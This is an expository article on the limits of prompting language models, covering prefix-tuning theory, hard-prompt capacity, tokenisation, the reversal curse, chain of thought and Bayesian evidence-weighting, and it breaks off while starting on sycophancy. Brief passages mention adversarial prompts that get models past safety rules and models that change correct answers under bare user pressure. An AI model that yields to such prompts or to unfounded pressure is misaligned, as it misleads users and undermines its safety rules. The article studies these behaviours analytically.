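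Tools can supply evidence that is easier to use than the original picture. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, March 2026) describes a system in which Google's Gemini Flash models could draw on an image, crop it, compare regions and sample colours. In an altered Hering figure, a line that normally only looks curved really is curved. The model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, but then often reported that the curved line was straight.

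Wang and Wang take this as a failure to draw the obvious conclusion. That may be right, but the model has to examine the annotated image with the same encoder, so it may have missed the gap between the two lines. Their colour example avoids this problem because the tool returns colour codes as text. The model clearly received the evidence, since it noticed that two codes differed, but it concluded that the colours were "effectively the same". It is less clear whether this was a mistake. The codes differ by a single step out of 256, and Wang and Wang report that image compression can shift a colour by several steps. They also don't say how often either kind of error occurred.

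A model has to use its tools to benefit from them. Vo and colleagues found that o4-mini used the available image tools on only 29.7% of questions. It answered 51.6% of those questions correctly, compared with 25.1% of all questions, but it may have used the tools on easier questions.

Training can do more than any of these prompts. Moondream-2B, a small model trained to point at objects, marked the correct number of legs on altered animals 74.4% of the time. The researchers counted the points it returned, so it had little chance to answer from memory. The way vision-language models are built therefore doesn't make the familiar answer unavoidable. Yet when Vo and colleagues told the five larger models to locate each leg before counting, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

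## What can no prompt change?

The experiments so far show only that particular prompts failed. When GPT-5 miscounted an altered animal's legs, a better wording might still have helped, and nobody can try every wording. Showing that no prompt would work requires a proof based on how the network computes. Such proofs always assume something about the network or the prompt, and several seem to contradict one another only because their assumptions differ.

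Researchers use "prompt" in several senses. A hard prompt is ordinary text. A soft prompt replaces the text with lists of numbers that needn't correspond to any token. A prefix inserts such lists in every layer. Every hard prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, and every soft prompt has an equivalent prefix. So if no prefix can do something, no text placed before the question can do it either.

### One layer, three words and a prefix

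Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose the layer is processing the end of a question and attends to three words. It gives each word a score, and $e$ raised to that score is the word's weight $w_j$. The word's share of attention $A_j$ and the layer's output $t$ are

$$A_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_r w_r}, \qquad t = \sum_j A_j v_j$$

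where $v_j$ is the list of numbers that word $j$ contributes. Now put one prefix token in front, with weight $w_0$ and contribution $v_0$. It adds $w_0$ to the total, so it takes a share $\alpha = w_0/(w_0 + \sum_r w_r)$, and the rest shrinks to fit:

$$A'_j = (1-\alpha)\,A_j, \qquad t' = \alpha\, v_0 + (1-\alpha)\,t$$

Here is an invented example:

| Token | Weight | Contribution | Share without prefix | Share with prefix |
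|---|---|---|---|---|
| "capital" | 6 | (1, 0) | 60% | 30% |
| "of" | 1 | (1, 1) | 10% | 5% |
| "Guinea" | 3 | (0, 1) | 30% | 15% |
| prefix | 10 | (0, 2) | – | 50% |

The prefix changes the output from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.35, 1.2), which is half of (0.7, 0.4) plus half of (0, 2). It halves every word's share of the attention, but "capital" still gets twice as much as "Guinea" and six times as much as "of". With a different question, the prefix might get a 20% share instead of 50%, but it would still move the output towards (0, 2). A longer prefix can move the output in several directions at once, though Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes hardly did this.

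A news report of the decree is also a prefix when it comes before the question, so it can't change how the question's words attend to one another in this layer. But the layer can still take "Ciudad de la Paz" from the report, and that may be enough to change the model's answer.

Some tasks need a new pattern of attention. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer network to sort ten digits into ascending order, and it was correct 91% of the time. When they retrained all its weights to sort in descending order, it reached 85%. When they trained only a one-token prefix for the descending task, it scored 0%. The network had learned to attend to the small numbers first, and the prefix couldn't make it start with the large ones.

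Prefixes were much better at selecting a skill the network already had. Another network had learned four tasks, which were sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two to every number, with nothing to indicate which task it faced. The right prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task from about 25% to between 90% and 98%. Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts can only bring out existing skills, an adversarial prompt that produces harmful output shows that safety training masked a skill rather than removing it.

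### Why the limit weakens with depth

The second layer works on the output of the first, which the prefix has already shifted. If $\mu$ is the prefix's contribution, the activations at position $i$ are $\alpha_i\mu + (1-\alpha_i)t_i$. The second layer computes the score for positions $i$ and $j$ by multiplying two such sums, which gives four parts: a constant, a part that depends only on $i$, a part that depends only on $j$, and a scaled-down version of the original score.

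The part that depends only on $j$ can change relative attention. If it raises the score of "Guinea" by two points and leaves the score of "capital" unchanged, the ratio of attention on "Guinea" to attention on "capital" grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A prefix still can't add a new part that depends on both positions together, as retraining can. But this calculation leaves out the feed-forward blocks, and a real model has dozens of layers, so this strict limit doesn't hold for real models.

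For deeper networks, Petrov and colleagues rely mainly on experiments. They trained a 40-layer network on the same four tasks and gave it ten-token prefixes for two tasks it had never seen. It reached 93% accuracy on sorting the numbers and then adding one to each, which combines two known skills, but only 1% on replacing each number with a count of how often it occurs. In a four-layer network, a small fine-tuning update solved the counting task 92% of the time, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0%. This is good evidence that prefixes are harder to train, but failing to find a suitable prefix doesn't prove that none exists.

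The first version of Petrov and colleagues' paper called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and said that prompts "cannot" make a model perform tasks that require new attention patterns. In the April 2024 revision, they changed "strictly" to "potentially" and "cannot" to "may not be able to". *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) then reported that prefixes significantly changed attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This doesn't contradict the one-layer proof, because the attention a prefix takes for itself and its effects on later layers also count as changes.

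Later evidence counts against Petrov and colleagues' prediction that no number of translation examples in the context would let a model translate a language it had never seen. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person who had learned from the same grammar book and example sentences. The model may have been combining skills it already had, such as using a dictionary. But if so, the theory is hard to apply, because nobody can say in advance which tasks need a completely new skill.

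### Can a prompt produce any function at all?

A later result by the same researchers seems to contradict that paper. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Each prefix token works like a table entry with a location and a value. The head compares the input with all the locations and returns a blend of the values, mostly from the nearest entries.

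Their network is "constructed rather than trained", with weights chosen to make this table work. The proof for a single head also uses a one-token input, so there is no relative attention among the question's words to change. For longer inputs, the built-in weights mix information between tokens, and the number of layers must grow with input length. The two papers are therefore compatible.

The table can also be extremely long. If each input is a list of $m+1$ numbers and the permitted error is $\epsilon$, the prefix length that the proof guarantees is sufficient grows like $\epsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$. At $m = 8$, the smallest case the theorem covers, this is $\epsilon^{-378}$, so halving the error multiplies the guaranteed length by $2^{378}$, which is more than $10^{113}$. A much shorter prefix might be enough, but the proof doesn't establish this.

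*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves a similar result for an untrained one-layer attention network with random weights, given the right soft prompt. Because the network is untrained, everything specific to the function has to come from the prompt. Universality is therefore a poor guide to what a user can achieve with a trained model, since the user would already need the answers to write the prompt.

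*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt is in effect a program that the transformer runs. The proof shows that such a transformer exists, but not that anyone has trained one.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats a trained network as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training, and a prompt as information about which of those tasks is the current one. On this view, for some target tasks no prompt will work, and only changing the weights can help. The intuition comes from Bayes' rule, under which no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

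### What ordinary text can and can't do

Counting shows why hard prompts are weaker than soft ones. With a vocabulary of three tokens, and questions and answers of one token each, there are $3^3 = 27$ possible rules for answering. There are only three one-token prompts, so most rules have no prompt that produces them. There are 27 three-token prompts, just enough for every rule, and each prompt could list the answers to the three questions. By contrast, Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft token can select any rule.

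A December 2025 review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, described prompting for functions on discrete inputs as unexplored. Yu, Liu and colleagues have since proved several results about text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026).

A complexity theorem shows that, given a transformer, a set of questions with desired answers and a limit on prompt length, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed prompt quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The proof uses transformers built to encode hard logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that good prompts are hard to find for deployed models, where people often find them by trial and error.

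Another theorem shows that for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers with low error through hard prompts alone, even if the prompt may grow polynomially with the answers. The result doesn't hold if answers have a maximum length, because a transformer designed around the questions can then produce them all.

Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average error per token, provided that the answer is long enough. Such a prompt can still change the whole answer. Suppose a user adds "write in French" and the model writes 1,000 tokens of French. The instruction might raise the probability of the first French word from 1 in 20,000 to 9 in 10. Once the answer has begun in French, the model would continue in French even without the instruction, so the instruction lowers the average error by only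 about 0.01 per token (in natural logarithms).

If a prompt is long enough compared with the answer, a model will give that answer nearly the same probability for any two questions with the same length and last token. This happens because the network can score the question's words only so far above the rest, so their share of attention shrinks as the prompt grows.

How long is long enough depends on the network. If a question word scores 20 points above every word in the prompt, it has $e^{20}$ times the weight of each, so it still gets half the attention among 485 million of them. The theorem doesn't show that crowding out happens at the lengths people use. (Yu and colleagues also prove that a prompt tuned on a set of examples reliably works on new ones only if the examples outnumber the prompt's tokens, roughly speaking.)

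The effect of length was tested on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model solved on its first attempt.

| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A short request for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for this problem | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

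The models did worse with the long prompt than with the single hint but far better than with no prompt, so the long prompt distracted them without making them lose track of the question. The hints summarized the solutions, which explains most of the improvement. The short request and no prompt gave identical totals for all four models, and did so again when each model had ten attempts. This is odd, because random sampling should have produced some differences.

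### Language as a narrow channel

A model can also fail because the prompt gives it too little information. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) treat language as a channel of limited capacity. Their main theorem is that if the tasks a user might have in mind carry more information than reaches the model, the model can't distinguish some of those tasks from each other. Its average error then can't fall to zero, however large the model or its training data.

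One example is a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If true severity runs from 0 to 1, severities of 0.41 and 0.49 are both reported as "5". If severity is spread evenly over each interval of width $\Delta = 0.1$, the best estimate for everyone who says "5" is 0.45. The average squared error is then $\Delta^2/12$, or about 0.0008, which no improvement in the model can reduce.

The patient could reduce this error by using more words. A report of "a bit over 4 out of 10" narrows the interval, and a hundred-point scale would cut the squared error by a factor of 100. A doctor on the telephone would face the same problem. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on the information that gets through, but doesn't establish what that limit is for any deployed model. A model that fails in this way never received the evidence, so it hasn't resisted any.

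Mguni and colleagues prove a second limit, for models whose safety rules exclude certain outputs. If the best output is excluded, some error will remain even when the model understands the task perfectly. For instance, if a rule caps the probability of an emergency that a medical model can report, the model would understate the most urgent cases. This limit follows almost directly from the assumption that the rule holds whatever the prompt, but adversarial prompts often get deployed models to break such rules.

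### Letters hidden inside tokens

A tokeniser may split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives one list of numbers for each piece, and those lists need not record the letters. The model has to learn spelling indirectly, from training text that spells words out or discusses them. In 2024 many chatbots wrongly said that "strawberry" contains two r's.

Models have trouble with spelling mainly because of their design. Developers choose the tokeniser before training, and no instruction changes how it splits a given piece of text. But a user can type a word with spaces between the letters, which usually gives each letter its own token and so shows the model the spelling. How well a model spells without such help depends on its learned weights.

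Current models that write a chain of thought usually get these questions right, because they can spell the word out before counting or run a short program. Errors are more likely with rare strings of letters, or when the model has to answer immediately.

### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer also learns who her son is. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but reverse questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. They called this the reversal curse. When they fine-tuned models on invented facts stated in one order, the models couldn't recall them in the other.

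The cause is the training method. A sentence that begins with Cruise and ends with his mother's name trains the model to predict her name from his, but not his from hers. If the sentence is in the context, however, the model can answer in either direction, because attention can find either name in the text and pick up the one linked to it. The design of the network therefore allows both directions, and training on reversed text as well as the original reduces the problem.

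A fact in the context can be more like a belief, by Stich's standard of inferential integration, than the same fact in the weights. Testing only whether the model can name a person's mother would not reveal this difference.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and training text usually states a well-known fact in both orders. The gap between recalling a fact in one order and in the other probably persists for obscure facts, since most developers still train models to predict text from left to right. An instruction to think about the fact backwards can't create the missing association. But a model with a search tool can put the relevant page into its context, and one that uses a chain of thought can list famous actors and recall each one's mother until one matches the name in the question.

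### A fixed number of layers for every token

No prompt can change the number of layers a token passes through, because the model's design fixes it. The number is the same whether the token completes "two plus two" or gives the result of a hundred-step calculation. A longer context gives each layer more text to attend to, but it doesn't add layers.

Suppose a ball is under the first of three cups. Someone swaps cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, and so on for a hundred swaps. A model that has to name the final cup immediately must combine all hundred swaps within its fixed number of layers. It can do some of this work in parallel, but it will probably fail if the list of swaps is long enough.

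A chain of thought turns this into many small tasks. After each swap, the model writes the ball's current position (2, then 3, then 1). Each position takes one pass through all the layers and depends only on the previous position and the next swap. An 80-layer model that writes 500 tokens performs 40,000 layer computations in sequence before it answers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 how much a transformer can gain by writing intermediate tokens before it answers. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, an idealised transformer that answers at once cannot solve some fairly simple problems for inputs of every length. If the number of intermediate tokens may grow polynomially with the length of the input, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but a real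 model still has to learn to choose useful steps. Developers now train leading models to do this, and many of these models write long chains of thought without being asked.

The written steps help with letters, reversed facts and long calculations in the same way, by putting into the context something that the model couldn't use from its weights or compute in one pass. They can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up. They can also do harm, because the model builds on any mistake it writes down. If it writes "3" instead of "2" after the first swap, it will follow the wrong cup from then on, even if it handles every later swap correctly.

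## Do models weigh evidence as a believer would?

How far a belief should move depends on how much evidence already supports it, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 1,000 times in 2,000. Both should expect heads half the time, but if the next five tosses all come up heads, the first person should raise their estimate a lot and the second should hardly change theirs. The experiments on false documents and flipped labels mostly recorded whether an answer changed, which doesn't show whether the model gave the evidence the right weight.

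### Adding up evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a person puts the odds that Equatorial Guinea has moved its capital at 1 to 20. They think a news report of the move is 100 times as likely to appear if the move happened as if it didn't. After reading the report, their odds should be 100 to 20, or 5 to 1 in favour. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

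$$\log \frac{p(c \mid \text{evidence})}{p(\text{not } c \mid \text{evidence})} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(\text{not } c)} + \log \frac{p(\text{evidence} \mid c)}{p(\text{evidence} \mid \text{not } c)}$$

In the example, $-3.0 + 4.6 = 1.6$. The first term, $-3.0$, is the prior, or what the person thought beforehand. Each independent piece of evidence adds its own amount, and the order doesn't matter. The scores a language model gives to tokens are already on this scale.

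### Examples and steering in one formula

Bigelow and colleagues use this rule to predict the combined effect of worked examples and activation steering. With flipped labels, for example, the words "positive" and "negative" have either kept their usual meanings or swapped them. The formula for the log-odds of the swap is

$$\log \frac{p(\text{swap})}{p(\text{usual})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + \delta$$

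Here $b$ is the prior, which is negative because training text nearly always uses the words normally. $N$ is the number of examples, all of which fit the swap, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ control how fast their evidence builds up. The last term, $\delta$, is the shift from steering, which is proportional to the steering strength.

The constant shift follows from the assumption that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. If a linear probe can read the log-odds from the activations $v$ as $u \cdot v$ plus a constant, then adding $2d$ to $v$ raises them by $2\,u \cdot d$, whatever $v$ was. Steering should therefore change the log-odds by the same amount after no examples as after a hundred, as a different prior would.

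With invented values of $-4$ for the prior, $0.5\sqrt{N}$ for the evidence and $+2$ for steering, the formula gives:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the swap | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 256 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

Without steering, the model needs 64 examples to reach even odds. Steering cuts this to 16.

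The first example adds 0.5 to the log-odds, while the sixty-fourth adds only about 0.03. A strict Bayesian would count independent examples equally, so this discount makes sense only if later examples partly repeat earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues included it because earlier studies had found that models behave this way. The total still grows without limit, so under the formula enough examples always outweigh the model's initial belief. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that extra flipped examples eventually stop helping, although very slow growth could look like a halt.

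The main tests gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of how a persona, such as a narcissist, would answer when asked whether they would say a given statement. Half the answers were "yes" and half were "no", so always saying "yes" wouldn't work. The researchers fitted the formula's constants at some steering strengths and predicted the average answers at others. Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at $r = 0.98$ for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and $r = 0.97$ for Gemma-2-9B.

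These correlations are high, but any curve that rises in about the right place would correlate well, because the probabilities run from near 0 to near 1. Predicting how many examples it takes to reach even odds is a harder test, and the correlation there was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen.

The flipped-label version used sentences from financial news and reassigned all three labels, "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The steering direction ran from the ordinary labelling to the new one. The formula fitted well, at $r = 0.96$, even though it assumes only two hypotheses.

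The formula fits only within limits. Beyond a certain steering strength, the answers drifted towards 50% however many examples the model had seen. Steering also had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The formula describes averages over many random sets of examples better than it describes individual runs. More importantly for revision, every example in the main tests supported the same persona, so the fit doesn't show how a model that has accepted a persona would respond to examples that count against that persona.

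### Coins that land heads too often

Coin flips allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. Someone who starts with no view about a coin, and then sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, should give heads a probability of

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

on the next toss. The two people at the start of this section should therefore move to 7/9, or 78%, and to 1006/2007, or 50.1%.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that all the models it tested began with a preference for heads. Models without instruction tuning changed little when told how often the coin landed heads, and still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Listing actual flips worked much better. As few as three flips brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true rate, although even 100 didn't bring them all the way.

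In another test, the coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and then 25% of the time for the next 50. The models adjusted faster than someone who counted every flip equally. To match them, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the old counts by a discount factor $\lambda$ before adding each new flip, which limits the effective memory to $1/(1-\lambda)$ flips. The best-fitting $\lambda$ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, or a memory of about eight flips, and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, or less than two. Instruction tuning also shortened the memory of Gemma-2-2B, but it lengthened Mistral-7B's from about three flips to eleven.

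Forgetting was useful here because the coin changed. But a model with an effective memory of two flips can't form a well-supported view of any coin, however many flips it is given. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence, and the researchers say they aren't claiming the models are explicitly Bayesian.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights one coin flip per turn for 100 turns. The small models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The prompt may explain part of that overshoot, because it said "Predict the next flip", and the best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is always "heads". In a second task, which avoids this problem, the larger models got better at working out what type of viewer had given a set of film ratings, but this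 didn't reliably improve their predictions of the same viewer's next rating.

### Imagined evidence shouldn't change a prediction

A different test needs no assumption about a model's prior. Suppose someone has seen six heads in eight tosses and so gives heads a probability of 7/10. They now imagine the next toss. If it is heads, their probability will rise to 8/11, and if it is tails, it will fall to 7/11. They expect heads 70% of the time, so the average is

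$$0.7 \times \frac{8}{11} + 0.3 \times \frac{7}{11} = 0.7$$

which is where they started. Imagining data can't, on average, teach anyone anything. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If $Z_i$ is the $i$-th outcome, then for every $k$

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to explain why the property matters. A company has results from 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to generate the other 50, to help decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the property, its forecast will drift as the results it generates are added to its input.

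Falck and colleagues tested whether models update as a Bayesian would by giving them 50 coin flips and having them generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 flips. Small errors could explain this, because a 1% chance of error at each step adds up to a 22% chance over 25 steps and 63% over 100. But the models also did badly over short runs on other data. All except GPT-3.5 failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short descriptions of patients. The researchers conclude that learning from examples in the context isn't Bayesian. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

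Passing the test wouldn't show that a model weighs evidence properly either. Someone who halves their old counts before each toss would pass, even though they overreact to every toss. From the same 7/10, heads would take them to 75% and tails to about 58%, and the weighted average is still 70%.

This person would fail another of Falck and colleagues' checks, which measures whether a model becomes more certain at the right rate as it sees more flips. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B became certain too slowly, while GPT-3 and Mistral-7B came closer to the correct rate.

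### How many observations is an answer worth?

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, argue that comparing next-flip predictions with the Bayesian answer does not show how much evidence is behind a prediction. In their terms, a belief's content is the current prediction, and its weight is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. The two people at the start of this section have beliefs with the same content but weights of 2 and 2,000.

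To measure weight, the researchers give a model evidence with a share $\pi$ of heads, then add $m$ new flips with a share $\kappa$ of heads. They repeat this with different shares and fit a line to the model's answers:

$$p_{\text{after}} = \text{constant} + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

The slope $a$ shows how much of the old belief remains, $S$ shows how strongly the new flips pull, and $w$ is the weight.

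Suppose an ideal observer sees 64 flips and then 16 more. The rule above gives

$$p_{\text{after}} = \frac{1 + 64\pi + 16\kappa}{82}$$

so $a = 64/82$, $S = 16/82$ and $w = 16 \times 64/16 = 64$, as it should be. If a model had slopes of 0.4 and 0.4 instead, its 64 flips would be worth only 16. A model that squeezes all its probabilities towards 50% isn't penalised, because both slopes shrink by the same factor.

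Li and colleagues presented the 64 flips either as a full record in order or as a summary of the number of heads and tails. They then asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads was on the next toss. Both formats give an ideal observer the same evidence, and the choice of question should also make no difference, so every number in the table should be 64.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
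|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave a record of 64 flips the weight of between 20 and 53 flips, and a summary the weight of between 9 and 151. Llama's figure of 25 for the record means little, since its estimate hardly depended on the record. Larger models did no better, as the three largest were wrong by a factor of 2.5 on average, compared with 2.1 for the others.

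The errors have no consistent direction, so a single adjustment could not correct them. Replacing a long conversation with a summary to save memory may therefore make a model too likely or too unlikely to change its answer later, even if the summary is accurate and leaves the current answer unchanged.

Comparing matched answers shows the same problem without fitted slopes. The researchers picked records and summaries that led a model to nearly the same next-toss estimate, then added the same sixteen flips. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about equally far after both.

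The smaller models mostly ignored how many flips a summary reported. When the stated total rose from 8 to 64, the weight they gave the summary should have grown eightfold, but in the three smallest models it changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5. People make a related mistake. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky found in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence is than on how much of it there is. Misjudging weight in this way doesn't obviously make a model less of a believer than a person who does the same.

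A model's response to evidence can also depend on layout, which is harder to justify. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next coin flip, its prediction responded to sixteen new flips with a slope of 0.36 if they began on a new line and 0.00 if they continued the line of the old record. The correct slope is 0.20 in both cases, since a line break gives no information about the coin.

### Statements, instructions and two ways of asking

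Li and colleagues' results can also partly explain why stating a coin's bias had so little effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. When Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to continue the sequence, its predictions followed a record of 64 flips with a slope of 0.74 and a stated rate with a slope of 0.01. When they asked it for an estimate instead, the slopes were 0.02 for the record and 0.99 for the stated rate. The stated rate therefore affected the model's estimates but had little effect on its predictions, which are what Gupta and colleagues measured. Anyone who says a model "believes" the coin favours heads has to specify which of the two they mean. Predictions and estimates agreed more closely in some of the larger models.

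Further coin flips should change a rate that someone has merely reported, but not one that the user has told the model to assume. When asked about the next 100 tosses, all six models kept the assumed rate, and all but Llama-3.1-8B revised the reported one. But when asked about the next toss, four of the models also revised the assumed rate. The wording of the question can evidently lead a model to treat an assumption somewhat like a report.

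The researchers also described the source of the report as right either 95% or 55% of the time. A good reasoner should discount the unreliable source from the start, and drop its claim sooner when the flips contradict it. Only Qwen3-32B did both. After sixteen new flips, the reliable source's report kept 83% of its effect on the model, and the unreliable source's report kept 45%.

### A steered answer with nothing behind it

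Steering can produce an answer without any evidence for it. Li and colleagues took the difference in activations between coin-flip records with 75% heads and those with 25% heads, then added it once, at the last few positions of a sixteen-flip record. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the predicted next flip about as much as real records with those shares of heads would.

Then they added sixteen new flips. The steered effect fell to at most 12% of its original size in Llama and 24% in Qwen, whereas the effect of a real record fell only to 42% or 43%. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, removed none of the steered effect, so the new evidence, rather than the added length, must have reduced it.

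Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. When the researchers steered it at sixteen positions, it kept 40% of the steered effect after the new flips, compared with 29% for a real record. Three quarters of its layers carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier position, which might let an injected answer persist. But it was the only model with this design that the researchers steered, and it is also newer and larger than the other two, so the design may not be the reason.

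Li and colleagues suggest that the models work out the amount of evidence behind an answer from the text each time they answer, rather than storing a count. On this account, a steered answer is fragile because no text supports it. Two further experiments fit this idea. Copying the activations from the end of a 64-flip record into an 8-flip record didn't increase the short record's weight. Hiding the first 48 flips of a 64-flip record from everything that came later left Llama with 29% of the record's weight, even though the network had already processed those flips.

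Writing the count down helped, as it should if the explanation is right. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new flips and answered from the total. The 64 flips then counted as 58 to 67 flips in either format. The models followed the written total even when they had miscounted.

Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record. The researchers could see only these models' replies, and Claude's reasoning can't be turned off, so the good results may also depend on the models writing out counts.

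### Do the two accounts conflict?

Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change of prior, yet in Li and colleagues' experiment sixteen coin flips removed most of steering's effect on the model's answer. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B but steered it differently, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Bigelow and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model read the examples, and Li and colleagues added it once. When Li and colleagues also kept adding it, the vector shifted Llama's log-odds by a constant amount that new evidence didn't remove, as the formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the shift grew as more flips arrived, which the formula doesn't predict.

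A constant shift is weak evidence that a model holds a changed belief, though, because the experimenter keeps reapplying it. The single addition better tests whether the model itself maintains the answer, and the two 8B models mostly didn't.

The formula also allows two cases with the same current answer to diverge when the same amount of evidence is added. In the invented example, 64 examples without steering and 16 with steering both give even odds. Sixteen more examples would raise the probability of the swap to 62% without steering and to 70% with it, because each new example counts for more when there are fewer old ones. So a close fit to current answers is compatible with Li and colleagues' main finding. The formula leaves out the form of the evidence, since $N$ is the same whether a prompt lists the examples or summarises them.

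The formula would probably need changes to cover revision, in which new evidence contradicts the old. One could test this by giving a model 64 examples of one persona followed by 16 of its opposite, and repeating the test with a summary in place of the first 64 examples.

Both papers also rely on evidence that comes in countable units, unlike most text. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. The ratings changed sensibly as the hero fell into a hole and later rescued the creatures trapped there. But the researchers note that evidence in free text is hard to model directly, because one sentence can matter far more than another.

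In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini how likely various hypotheses about real datasets were, with and without earlier findings in its context. They then showed it the result of testing each hypothesis. Without the earlier findings, about 85 of every 200 results changed its stated belief substantially. Supplying the 25 most relevant findings prevented roughly 45 of these large changes but created about 14 new ones. In those new cases, the findings had moved the model away from the view it took after seeing the result. In longer runs, supplying every earlier finding worked slightly worse than supplying 25. Extra evidence would not make an ideal reasoner's predictions worse on average.

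## Do models revise for evidence or for pressure?

Unlike a new coin flip, which is always evidence about the coin, a user's objection may not be evidence of anything. In the example of the capital, a later decree was a reason to reconsider and "Are you sure?" was not. A model that changes its answer in both cases is no more like a believer than one that changes it in neither. The first model may be able to revise, as Helton requires, but it lacks the stability that Schwitzgebel asks for. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's excessive tendency to go along with the user.

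### Two rates instead of one

An experimenter can test whether a model responds to evidence or to pressure by challenging the same answer in two separate conversations, once with a relevant reason and once with only doubt, repetition or a claim of authority. Both challenges should come at the same point in the conversation, because a model's own earlier answer can also make it less likely to change. The table shows invented results for four models, each challenged 100 times in each way.

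| Model (invented numbers) | Changes after a good reason | Changes after bare doubt | Overall rate of change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 45% | +70 |
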